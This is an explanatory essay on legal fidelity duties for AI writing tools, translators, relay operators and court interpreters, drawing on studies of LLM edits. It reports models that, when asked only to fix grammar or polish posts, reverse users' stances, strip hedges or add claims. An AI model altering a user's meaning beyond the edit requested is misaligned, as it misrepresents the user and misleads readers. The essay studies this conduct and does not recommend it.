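# Legal duties of fidelity for tools that transform user speech

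## What is a fidelity duty, and which tools could owe one?

A fidelity duty is a legal obligation not to change the meaning of someone else's message while passing it on or reworking it. Court interpreters owe a strict form of this duty. Telegraph companies owed the senders of telegrams a weaker one, and a newspaper editor owes very little to a reader who writes a letter to the paper. All three are intermediaries, handling a message between its author and its audience.

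Software such as autocorrect, machine translation, "improve my post" buttons and writing assistants now does much of this work. The newer tools run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a billion people use LLMs, most often for help with writing. Its experiments also show the models changing what writers meant when asked only to fix grammar. Whether anyone is legally responsible for such a change depends largely on rules that courts and legislatures made for other intermediaries.

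A customer types one line about a roofer into a review site and lets a writing tool work on it. The customer is the user, the company that supplies the tool is the vendor, the typed line is the source text, and what the tool returns is the output. Here are three possible outputs.

| | Wording |
|---|---|
| Source text | roofer came 2 days late and the leak is not fully fixed |
| Version A | The roofer came two days late, and the leak is not fully fixed. |
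| Version B | The roofer came two days late, and the leak is now fully fixed. |
| Version C | The roofer took my money and never came back to fix the leak. |

Version A tidies the grammar and punctuation. Version B differs from A by one letter, "now" instead of "not", which turns an unresolved complaint into a report of a finished job. Version C keeps the customer's displeasure but replaces the delay and the partial repair with an accusation of pocketing the payment. B and C both contain a material change, one that would lead an ordinary reader to understand something different in a way that matters. A duty that covers only material changes would permit A and forbid B and C. A court interpreter has a stricter duty to preserve the speaker's register as well as the meaning, and even A might fail that standard because it makes a hurried customer sound composed.

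### Fidelity and truth

Suppose the roofer did stop the leak, and the customer is mistaken or lying. Version A is still the faithful output, even though version B is now, by accident, accurate about the leak. Fidelity depends on whether the output matches the source text, not on whether it is true, so a faithful tool passes on a false statement unchanged.

Courts accept this consequence for interpreters. Nevada Courts' *COPC Commentary 2025* (2025) requires them to interpret every spoken statement, however rambling or incoherent, including "apparent misstatements". Computer scientists make the same distinction when they classify language models' errors, which they call hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a factuality error as one that contradicts real-world knowledge and a faithfulness error as one that departs from the text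 the model was given. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying the regulator rejected it is unfaithful, even if the article is wrong.

Some scholars want a duty of truth as well. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose one for LLM providers, aimed at what they call careless speech, meaning confident, plausible output that contains subtle inaccuracies. They surveyed EU law and found few truth duties, most of them limited to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. Their proposal fits a chatbot answering a question better than a tool editing a review. A tool that "corrected" the customer's claim about the leak, with no knowledge of the roof, would attribute to the customer a view the customer does not hold. The two duties need not conflict,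 because a vendor can design its tool to flag a doubtful claim for the user to check, or to decline the job, without changing the message.

### What the tools do to a text

The usual academic name for this field comes from *AI-Mediated Communication*, by Hancock, Naaman and Levy. The paper defines the term as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. It sorts the tools along several dimensions, including magnitude, which ranges from fixing a spelling mistake to composing an entire message. Magnitude is a poor guide to harm, as the single letter in version B shows. It is more useful to ask what job the tool undertakes, because the job determines what the user can expect it to leave unchanged.

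A correcting tool undertakes to change the least, fixing errors and leaving everything else intact. But a tool asked only for corrections can still change the meaning, as version B does. In a real example, a student essay used by Abdulhai and colleagues argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Asked for a grammar edit, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*.

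Rewriting tools are allowed to change wording and tone, which makes the boundary harder to place. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, clicks a button to improve the post, and gets back a call to "revolutionize education for every student". The rewrite keeps the user's position but removes the caution, and people who know the user might well care about that. LinkedIn offered a tool of this sort for more than two years. In July 2026, the company replaced it with a proofreading feature meant to preserve the user's voice, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*.

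Translation replaces every word, so a duty of fidelity can apply only to the meaning, and translators sometimes have to add meaning. Japanese, for example, often omits the subject of a sentence. Unseen Japan cites a post that reads, in effect, "Finally did it." A human reader fills in who did what from context, while a machine guesses. A duty to add nothing would be impossible to keep in such cases. Transcription is simpler because the words are supposed to stay the same, so a misheard "not" is plainly an error.

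Summarising tools leave things out by design. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting model errors, sensibly treats omission as an error only where the task calls for a complete account, but always treats contradicting the input as one. A summary of the roofer review could fairly drop the two-day delay, but not the words "not fully". Where a tool condenses many reviews at once, no single customer's meaning sets the standard. Google's *AI-powered review summaries* come with a required notice, "Summarized with Gemini", and a link to the underlying reviews, so readers can at least see that the wording is not a customer's.

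Tools that write from a short cue are at the far end. Google Maps now uses a user's photographs to suggest captions, which the user can edit or delete, according to Android Authority's *Google Maps just made it way easier to review your favorite places*. A picture without words provides no source text, so there is almost nothing to which a fidelity duty could apply. But a customer who asks a tool to expand a written cue, such as the roofer line, into a full review lets it choose the phrasing, and perhaps some of the emphasis, but hardly lets it invent misconduct. Version C goes beyond anything the cue supports.

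A single product can do nearly all of these jobs. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* describes commands to proofread, to rewrite in a friendly, professional or concise tone, to summarise, and to compose a new text from a description. Any sensible duty would have to depend on which command the user chose, because a single standard would be too strict for composing or too loose for proofreading.

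### Who starts the change

With Apple's menu, the user asks for the change and can review the result before sending it. This matters legally because people adopt a text, meaning they make it their own, by signing, sending or approving it. Hancock and colleagues make a similar point about suggested email replies, where the sender keeps substantial control by choosing, editing or ignoring a suggestion. It is doubtful how much protection the chance to review gives in a case like version B, since people skim sentences they believe they wrote.

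Other tools act by default. Autocorrect changes words as the user types unless the user has turned it off. In April 2026 the social network X began automatically translating posts for users worldwide with its AI model Grok. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that anyone who prefers the original can switch the feature off. That setting is for readers, however, and authors have their posts translated without asking for it and usually without a chance to check the translation.

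Some platforms rework a text without asking its author. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts* reported that Instagram was attaching machine-written headlines to users' posts for display in Google results. Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts* added the case of a staff member who posted about Bloomhunter, a board game he had designed, and received a description promoting a different game, Floramino. Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that such titles "may not always be 100% accurate". Users could opt out only by disabling search indexing, apparently for everything they post.

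CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) recounts how Google's Discover feed put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that reported the opposite. Google says such lines are titles for trending topics, but CJR observes that they look like headlines and often link to just one story. Authors do not see these lines before they appear and so have not adopted them, which makes the moral case for a duty stronger than it is for a tool the user chose. The contractual case may well be weaker, since the publisher did not order the service.

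### Who can be harmed

Version B misrepresents the user and misleads the reader, to the roofer's benefit. The customer appears to vouch for a repair that failed, and the roofer could use the review as evidence if the two later argue over the bill. A neighbour might also hire the roofer because of the review.

Version C harms the neighbour, the customer and the roofer. The neighbour now avoids a roofer who was merely late and did incomplete work, and the customer appears to have made an accusation of dishonesty they never intended. The roofer may have a claim in defamation, the branch of law that protects reputation against false statements. Such a claim requires publication, which means communicating the statement to anyone other than the person it is about. Posting a review meets this requirement.

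A fidelity duty would be owed to the user and would protect the other two only as far as their interests match the user's. If the customer had typed version C as a deliberate lie, a perfectly faithful tool would have polished the lie, and the roofer would be no better off. A third party can also be harmed when the user has expressed little meaning to preserve. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamation over its search autocomplete suggestions, and Wachter and colleagues base part of their proposal on that decision.

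### Where a duty could come from

The most obvious source of a fidelity duty is contract. A vendor owes its customers what it promised them, so if it sells a feature as proofreading that leaves the user's voice unchanged, a customer whose voice is changed can cite that promise. Vendors' notices may weaken such a claim. Wachter and colleagues collected several, including OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts". That warning concerns truth, and arguably does not cover a tool that misstates the user's own sentence. Contract also generally protects only the parties to it, which excludes the neighbour and the roofer, who agreed to nothing with the vendor.

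People outside the contract can sue in negligence. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused damage of a kind the courts compensate. A patient who falls ill because a translation tool garbled the dose on a medicine label would have a plausible claim. The customer in version B would find it harder to recover damages, because courts in the United States and England are reluctant to award them for purely financial loss, and more reluctant still for embarrassment. Because the duty is only to take reasonable care, a vendor that tested its tool properly might also escape liability for an occasional erroneous "now".

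Agency law would give the user the most protection. An agent agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control, and owes the principal loyalty, care and obedience to instructions. An agent told to fix the grammar of a complaint has no authority to change its substance. Hancock and colleagues liken the user and the tool to a principal and an agent, but they borrow the idea from economics, and the legal version fits these tools badly. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it and incapable of being an agent. The vendor would have to be the agent, but a company that serves millions of people on its own standard terms is hardly under the control of any one of them.

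Legislatures can avoid these difficulties by imposing the duty directly. Congress did so for telephone relay services, in which an operator voices what a deaf caller types. Section 225 of the Communications Act directs the federal regulator to prohibit operators from intentionally altering a relayed conversation. Court rules can have a similar effect, and Indiana's courts impose much the same obligation on interpreters as Nevada's do. A professional code is weaker. The Translator's Charter, an international statement of translators' rights and obligations, has no legal force of its own (Basalamah, 2004, *Du droit à l'éthique du traducteur*).

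Owing no duty is different from being immune from suit. A person who is owed a duty has a claim when it is broken, but an immunity defeats that claim even if the defendant behaved badly. The leading example is Section 230, the US statute under which online services are generally not liable as publishers of content supplied by others. If the customer writes version C unaided and posts it, the roofer can sue the customer but generally not the review site, however careless the site was. Removing the immunity would not create a fidelity duty, so the customer whom version B misrepresents would still have to find one in contract, negligence, agency or statute.

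Existing law treats different human intermediaries very differently. A court interpreter must convey the speaker's meaning, including any mistakes. A telegraph company had to transmit the words with care but could often limit its liability for errors by contract. A ghostwriter may invent whole passages, which become the client's once the client approves them. A newspaper editor can refuse to print a reader's letter or cut it to a third of its length, and will rarely face a claim unless the cuts make the reader appear to say something damaging that the letter did not contain.

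## How often do AI writing tools change what the user meant?

Published figures range from under 1% of texts to over 60%, depending on the task, the model and what the researchers counted as a change. The rate matters for the law because a legislature could leave a very rare fault to ordinary contract claims, but a fault that appears in one edit in ten looks more like a product defect. Most of the figures come from three studies published in 2026, none of which counted material changes directly.

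### Essays written or edited with a chatbot

In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five of them, chosen at random, wrote alone. The other 55 could use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked, and about half of them relied on it heavily, generating 40% or more of their text. A second model then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 34% of the heavy users' essays would be.

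The heavy users chose to rely on the tool that much, so this comparison is not randomised. People with no firm view about money may have handed over more of the writing. There is also no source text to compare with, since nobody knows what the heavy users would have written unaided. The heavy users reported that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as the people who wrote alone.

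A second experiment comes closer to the roofer's review because it starts from human drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert, and revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to three small commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) with five kinds of instruction: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, fix the grammar, finish the essay, or expand it. This let them compare each model's revision with the author's own.

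To measure the difference, they converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The distance between two lists represents how much the meaning changed. The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly, in many directions. The models' revisions generally changed it more, and mostly in the same direction, towards a more favourable view of self-driving cars.

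The researchers report that meaning shifted significantly even when they asked only for grammar edits. Claude Haiku was making one of these edits when it reversed the student's point about perks and cons. It also dropped the student's "perhaps" and added a condition, "until we can implement them efficiently". The result makes little sense, because a claim in the technology's favour is now given as a reason for concluding that America is not ready for it.

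It is less clear how common such edits are. On one embedding model, a bare request to fix the grammar moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013. When the request came with the expert's comments, the shift rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Some of those comments concerned claims, evidence and reasoning, so the model received conflicting instructions. The "minimal edits" condition has a similar problem, because its prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which few users would call minimal. On a second embedding model, the bare grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini measured 0.039 and 0.051, against 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal edits" condition. A plain grammar request therefore changed little on average. The self-driving passage proves that a serious reversal is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

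### Posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the equivalent of an "improve my post" button. They took real tweets on six topics from a 2016 research dataset, up to 200 for and 200 against each topic, and asked nine models to improve or polish them or make them more engaging. Eight of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Every request included a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

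The researchers used five embedding models to compare each post with the average of human posts labelled "in favour" and the average of those labelled "against", then combined the results into a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias of an edit is the edited post's score minus the original's. One user had written, with some irony, that wanting to make the world a better place apparently made them ugly, and added the hashtag #feminist. That post scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rewrote this as a post by someone "proud to stand up" and "unapologetically beautiful", which scored 0.965, giving a bias of +0.261.

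Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns. Partisan bias alone doesn't explain why a tool would favour both Clinton and Trump. Part of the effect may be that these models turn complaint into approval. If so, the problem would extend well beyond politics, for example to a customer's complaint about a roofer.

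These averages leave out the worst cases, in which the edited post took the opposite side from the original. The researchers thought users would be unlikely to share such posts, so they reported them separately from the main analysis. The reversal rates are the most useful numbers in the paper for legal purposes. For each topic, the table gives the share of posts originally against it that the classifiers scored as in favour after editing.

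| Topic | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 3.6% |

In the other direction, Luna turned between 0.5% and 2.7% of supportive posts into opposing ones. Some reversals are indisputable. For example, Llama 3.1 8B changed a post tagged #AbortionIsMurder into one tagged #ProChoice. Others may be measurement errors. The classifiers mislabeled about 18% of the human posts on feminism, and because the sample contained only originals they had labeled correctly, any mislabeled output would look like a reversal. The request to make a post "more engaging" also invites bigger changes than a request to polish it.

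Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what such biases would do to a whole network. In the standard model they adapted, a person's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions their contacts appear to hold. An AI tool alters the second part, because contacts see the edited posts. The people it influences then write new posts, which the tool shifts again. In the simplest version, everyone uses the tool, everyone is equally stubborn, and influence is evenly balanced across the network. The final shift in average opinion is then the one-off bias multiplied by

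(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

where λ is the weight people give to their original opinion and m is the weight the tool leaves on the opinion it edits. With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.8, the factor is about 1.6. The researchers also simulated a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with Gemma editing what 60% of them posted about abortion. There the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias.

That is the highest ratio across the settings they tried, and a ratio can be large because the underlying bias is tiny. The simulation also depends on assumed levels of stubbornness, and the researchers call for a large study on a live platform. Even if the effect is real, it affects the public rather than an identifiable user, so a duty owed to each user would be a poor remedy. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that current EU law would prevent it either.

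### How strongly the user meant it

An edit can keep the user on the same side of an argument and still change how firmly they appear to hold their view. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this with the stance preservation rate. A model receives a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", then writes a short argument for that stance. A fresh copy of the model, which isn't told the stance, reads the argument and picks one of the same five options. The stance preservation rate is the probability that the two stances match, averaged over the five stances and 112 propositions, with 100 repetitions of each. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give 0.2.

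The full results form a transition matrix, a grid with one row for each starting stance. This is GPT-5.4's row for "agree":

| Stance read back | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree or disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.777 | 0.147 | 0.000 | 0.076 |

GPT-5.4 preserved a mild "agree" about one time in seven. It usually made the agreement stronger, and about one time in thirteen it changed it to disagreement. Its chances of preserving each of the five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", were 0.996, 0.147, 0.703, 0.136 and 0.982. Their average, 0.593, is its stance preservation rate.

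None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the default prompts. Telling GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer raised its score to 0.637, and also letting it reason for longer raised it to 0.775. However, the longer reasoning lowered the survival of neutral positions from 0.721 to 0.607.

This study starts from a stance label rather than a human draft, so it does not measure how tools edit existing text. A user who supplies a full paragraph gives a tool far more information. Some of the loss also comes from how the model reads the arguments rather than how it writes them. Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on whether to abandon AI. By majority vote, the readers took all 20 arguments written for "disagree" as "disagree", while GPT-5.4 read every one as "disagree strongly". The writing did fail for "agree", where the model was supposed to argue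 mildly for abandoning AI but the readers found that all 20 arguments opposed it.

### From a score to a material change

Embedding distance is a weak test of material change, which depends on what an ordinary reader would understand. Versions A and B of the roofer review differ by one letter and would probably have similar embeddings, although one reports a leak and the other a repair. A complete rewording that kept every claim could easily be further from the original.

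The stance preservation rate has the opposite weakness, since it counts any shift on a five-point scale as a failure. GPT-5.4 lost the original stance in about 41% of cases, but most of those were mild views that came back as strong ones. Reversals made up 1.8% of all cases, and neutral positions that turned into opinions another 5.9%. If only those two kinds of change are material, the failure rate drops to about 8%. Whether a stronger tone is material depends on the setting, and it might matter far more in a reference for a former employee than in a post about fuel tax.

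Because the legal test is about readers, experiments with human readers are better evidence. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs on political questions. One of three AI models then wrote a version from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer could edit the result. About 10,000 other people judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. Writers with AI help came across as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. Across 20 such scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating to work from and 6.0 when it had a full paragraph to improve. An average change of a few points does not establish that the meaning of any particular paragraph changed.

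A claim-by-claim comparison is closer to what a court would do. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of software that predicts whether research papers will be accepted, applies this kind of check to polished paragraphs. An edit passes only if it keeps the same claims at the same strength and scope, keeps the numbers and attributions, and doesn't add or remove hedges or evidence. Version A of the review would pass, and versions B and C would fail. The edit that removed the student's "perhaps" would also fail, so the check is stricter than a rule limited to material changes.

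A customer suing over a single review would not need these scores, because a judge can compare the source text with the output. The studies are more useful for showing that a vendor could have foreseen the problem, which matters in a negligence claim. The vendor could reply that the researchers tested other models with other prompts, mostly on political opinions.

### Stronger models and human editors

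That reply is somewhat persuasive, because several of the tested models are small or old. The three that edited the student essays were cheap models from 2024 and 2025, and Röttger and colleagues ran their main study in the summer of 2025. But newer models are not reliably more faithful. Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, yet GPT-5.4 preserved stances less well than the older GPT-4.1, which scored 0.686.

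Long jobs remain difficult even for large models. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on extended editing work in 52 professional fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted an average of a quarter of the content over 20 interactions. Their errors were sparse but severe. The documents included code and music notation, so the figure is weak evidence about a one-line review and more relevant to someone who repeatedly passes a contract or report through a tool.

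Better instructions reduce unwanted changes in some settings. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), five leading models often rewrote far more of a nearly correct program than the repair required, and telling them to preserve the original code reduced the excess. Instructions helped less with opinions. When Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, the shift towards more extreme opinions fell only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the system generate several drafts and pick the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's stance cut the shift to 3.4 points. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text to their own also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. A vendor that makes its tool more faithful in this way may therefore lose some users.

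*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another option, which is to train models by rewarding them for editing arguments as people do. Its best-rated examples include edits as small as changing "not mix" to "remain separate", while the worst-rated replace the author's argument with unrelated text.

These studies offer only partial baselines for how often a human editor makes the same mistakes. The students who revised their own essays knew what they meant, unlike an outside editor. Expert corrections of learners' English are a closer match. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) compares such corrections with versions by GPT-4o mini, and notes that models asked to fix grammar without limits routinely over-correct, mixing necessary repairs with stylistic preferences. However, the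 study tested how well software could still identify a writer's first language, not whether the edits preserved the writer's meaning.

### Whether anyone notices

Users may change little when they review AI output before sending it, though vendors can point to that review as a safeguard. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, writers told to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. In a follow-up, some writers had to acknowledge a warning, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or on which version they preferred. The researchers acknowledge that people might take more care with a job application or a legal complaint than with a paid survey.

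Readers are no better placed to notice a change. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 LinkedIn users a mix of original and AI-altered posts without labels. Participants identified which were which correctly 49% of the time, about the same as chance. One prompt had told the model to add an idea that was not in the original post, and readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy. A neighbour who reads version C of the roofer review would probably not realise that the accusation came from software.

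### When the tool puts it better

The same experiments contain the best evidence that these tools help people say what they mean. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and convenience probably doesn't explain this, because they had already written their own version. In about half of those cases, or roughly a third of the total, they said the AI text reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

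This is a problem for every measure that starts from the user's draft, because if the draft expressed the user's opinion badly, a text that moves away from it may be closer to what they think. A strict duty to preserve the source text would then forbid an improvement that the user wanted. However, the writers in this study generally disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that made them seem so. The tool may also influence the opinion itself. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on two experiments, with over 2,500 participants, in which researchers deliberately biased the suggestions people saw while writing short essays. If such suggestions change minds, a user could sincerely endorse a text that they would have rejected before seeing them.

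Second-language writers may have the most to gain, but the evidence about them in these studies is indirect. Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native speakers. In the UK study, AI help roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker. The effects were also larger where the unaided writing was weaker. People whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 for those who already seemed confident. Someone who writes English with difficulty may welcome this help, but may also be less likely to notice when it changes their meaning, for example by replacing "not" with "now".

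## What do interpreters, translators and relay operators owe the speaker?

The clearest fidelity duty in US statute law applies to telephone relay operators, who read a deaf caller's typed words aloud and type back the spoken reply. Congress created a national relay service in 1990 as part of the Americans with Disabilities Act. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, to write rules that "prohibit relay operators from intentionally altering a relayed conversation" (47 U.S.C. § 225).

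The FCC's rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, repeats the ban on intentional alteration and also requires operators to relay all conversation verbatim. The verbatim requirement does not mention intent, so an operator who carelessly drops a "not" appears to violate this requirement but not the ban on intentional alteration.

The verbatim duty has a few exceptions. An operator may summarise if the user specifically asks for it, and may interpret a call in American Sign Language if the user asks for that. Operators who repeat the words of people with speech disabilities may help the call proceed, provided the user keeps control and does not object. The duty also does not override laws against using telephone facilities for illegal purposes. All but the last of these exceptions depend on the user's wishes, so an operator has no authority to soften a deaf customer's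 complaint to a roofer because it seems too harsh.

Related rules forbid operators to refuse calls, limit their length or disclose what the parties said. With narrow exceptions, operators also may not keep a record of the conversation after the call ends. This protects the caller's privacy but makes the fidelity duty harder to enforce. The FCC must resolve a complaint within 180 days, but a caller who suspects that an operator changed a sentence may have little evidence.

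### When software relays the call

The statutory ban suits a human operator better than a machine, because speech recognition software that gets a word wrong has not intentionally altered anything. The FCC's *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018) nevertheless approved captions produced by speech recognition alone for people who can speak on the telephone but have difficulty hearing. The FCC (2021) let one company, ClearCaptions, charge the public relay fund for fully automatic captions, subject to verification that the service met the minimum standards for relay.

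Those standards did not include a numerical requirement for accuracy. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), the report of a working group of providers, academics and disability advocates, found that nobody was measuring internet-based telephone captions against a standard for accuracy or delay, 20 years after captioned calls began. The FCC has a laboratory that tests providers, and automatic captions have generally matched or beaten those made with human help there. The fund also pays less for automatic captions, at $1.05 a minute compared with $1.40 for those made with human help.

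Both rates appear in the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from January. By then the FCC had also certified two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, to relay typed calls in both directions without an operator. In the notice, the FCC asks whether every provider should have to offer a human alternative, whether it should withhold payment from services that perform badly, and whether typed relay needs a stricter accuracy standard than captions. Most caption users can hear some of the call and may notice a mistake, but most users of typed relay have only the text.

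In a video relay call, a deaf person signs to an interpreter, who speaks to the other party. One proposal in the notice is to show the signer live captions of what the interpreter says aloud. The FCC cites the statutory ban on altering conversations in support. A signer who reads English could then correct a mistake during the call, which is more useful than a complaint six months later. The verbatim rule has not changed, since an FCC order of August 2026 amended the same section only to remove an obsolete text format.

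### The court interpreter's oath

Court interpreters personally take on a duty of fidelity. Federal Rule of Evidence 604 requires an interpreter to be qualified and to swear or affirm that they will make "a true translation". The rule does not define "true", so professional codes supply the detail. The National Center for State Courts' model code, which many states have adapted, requires interpreters to render speech completely and accurately, without altering, omitting, adding or explaining anything. The National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators also expects its members to preserve register, style and tone, including hedges, false starts and repetitions.

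If a witness swears at the prosecutor, the interpreter has to translate the profanity. A muddled answer should be just as muddled in English, because a tidier version might make the witness more believable. Interpreters should ask rather than guess when they did not hear or understand something, and should correct their own mistakes on the record. By this standard, the AI edit that removed a student's "perhaps" would be a breach even if it had changed nothing else in the argument.

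This duty also protects people other than the speaker. The jury relies on the English version to decide whom to believe, and that version usually becomes the official record. An interpreter hired by the defence therefore cannot improve the defendant's answers, even if the defendant would want that. Users of an AI writing tool, by contrast, normally want it to make them sound better.

EU law defines the standard by its purpose. Directive 2010/64/EU gives suspects in criminal proceedings a right to interpretation and to translation of essential documents. The quality must be "sufficient to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings", and in particular must let suspects understand the case against them and defend themselves. The directive binds governments rather than individual interpreters, and requires governments to let suspects complain about poor quality. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice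 ruled in *IS*, a Hungarian case, that national courts must also be able to review the quality of the interpretation. An interpreter who made a witness slightly more polite might satisfy the directive while breaching an American code, so the directive is closer to a duty that covers only material changes.

### Whose words does the jury hear?

Suppose a suspect confesses in Haitian Creole and an interpreter puts the confession into English for a police officer. At trial, the prosecution wants the officer to repeat the confession. The officer understood only the interpreter, so the court has to decide whether the English statement is the suspect's or the interpreter's.

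The answer matters because of the hearsay rule, which generally excludes a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove what it asserts. A defendant's own statement is not hearsay when offered against that defendant, so the officer can repeat the English words in court if they are legally the suspect's. If they are the interpreter's, the prosecution needs another basis for admitting them and may have to call the interpreter as a witness.

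Many US courts attribute the interpreter's words to the suspect by treating the interpreter as a "language conduit", an intermediary that passes on another's words and adds none of its own. The leading case is *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An undercover drug agent had met the defendant several times in Paris but could not understand her language. A friend of the agent's informant interpreted, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Garcia*, and never testified.

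The court declined to treat every interpreter as a conduit. As the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Lucas-Hernandez* (2024) explains, the question in each case is whether the translated words "fairly should be considered the statements of the speaker". Judges consider four factors:

- which side supplied the interpreter
- whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or distort
- the interpreter's qualifications and language skill
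- whether what people did afterwards was consistent with the translation.

If the interpreter passes the test, the hearsay objection fails. In the Ninth Circuit, passing also defeats any objection under the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause, which entitles accused people to confront the witnesses against them. The court reasons that defendants cannot complain that they had no chance to cross-examine themselves.

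Most of these factors concern the interpreter's honesty and skill. Only the last concerns the accuracy of the translation itself, and it can reveal a mistake only if the mistake would have affected what people did next. If an interpreter told the roofer that the leak was "now" fixed, and the customer kept ringing to demand another visit, the calls would suggest an error. A mistake about the number of days' delay might not show in anyone's later conduct. Defendants may also find the other factors hard to contest. The Ninth Circuit (2024) applied the test to a government-provided interpreter and observed that the defendant, Khan, had pointed to no specific evidence of bias.

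In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court weakened the constitutional half of this theory by holding that a judge's finding of reliability is not enough to admit some out-of-court statements, including answers to police interrogation. The accused must be able to cross-examine whoever made the statement, unless that person is unavailable and the accused had an earlier chance to do so. The *Nazemian* factors largely assess reliability, which is no longer enough for these statements.

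The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, drew that conclusion in 2013. Manoucheka Charles had arrived at Miami airport from Haiti with an altered travel document, and the only disputed issue was whether she knew it was fraudulent. An officer questioned her through a telephone interpreter working under a government contract. The officer told the jury that she had noticed on the plane that the document was "illegal" because it "didn't fit her profile". The prosecution had no other evidence of her knowledge, and it did not call the interpreter.

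Judge Barkett (2013), in *United States v. Charles*, reasoned that Charles's statements in Creole were separate from the interpreter's statements in English. The officer had understood only the English, so he could testify only to what the interpreter said. The jury had therefore heard the interpreter's statements, and Charles had a right to cross-examine her. Barkett stressed that interpreters convey concepts rather than translating word for word, and that much of a speaker's meaning depends on context the listener has to supply. Charles's lawyer could not ask which Creole word had become "illegal", or whether it could have meant something milder.

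Charles still lost, because her lawyer had not raised this objection at trial. That meant she had to show that the error was "plain", and no binding precedent had yet settled the point. The opinion also left the conduit theory in place for hearsay in the Eleventh Circuit, so an interpreter's words may count as the defendant's under the rules of evidence and as the interpreter's under the Constitution.

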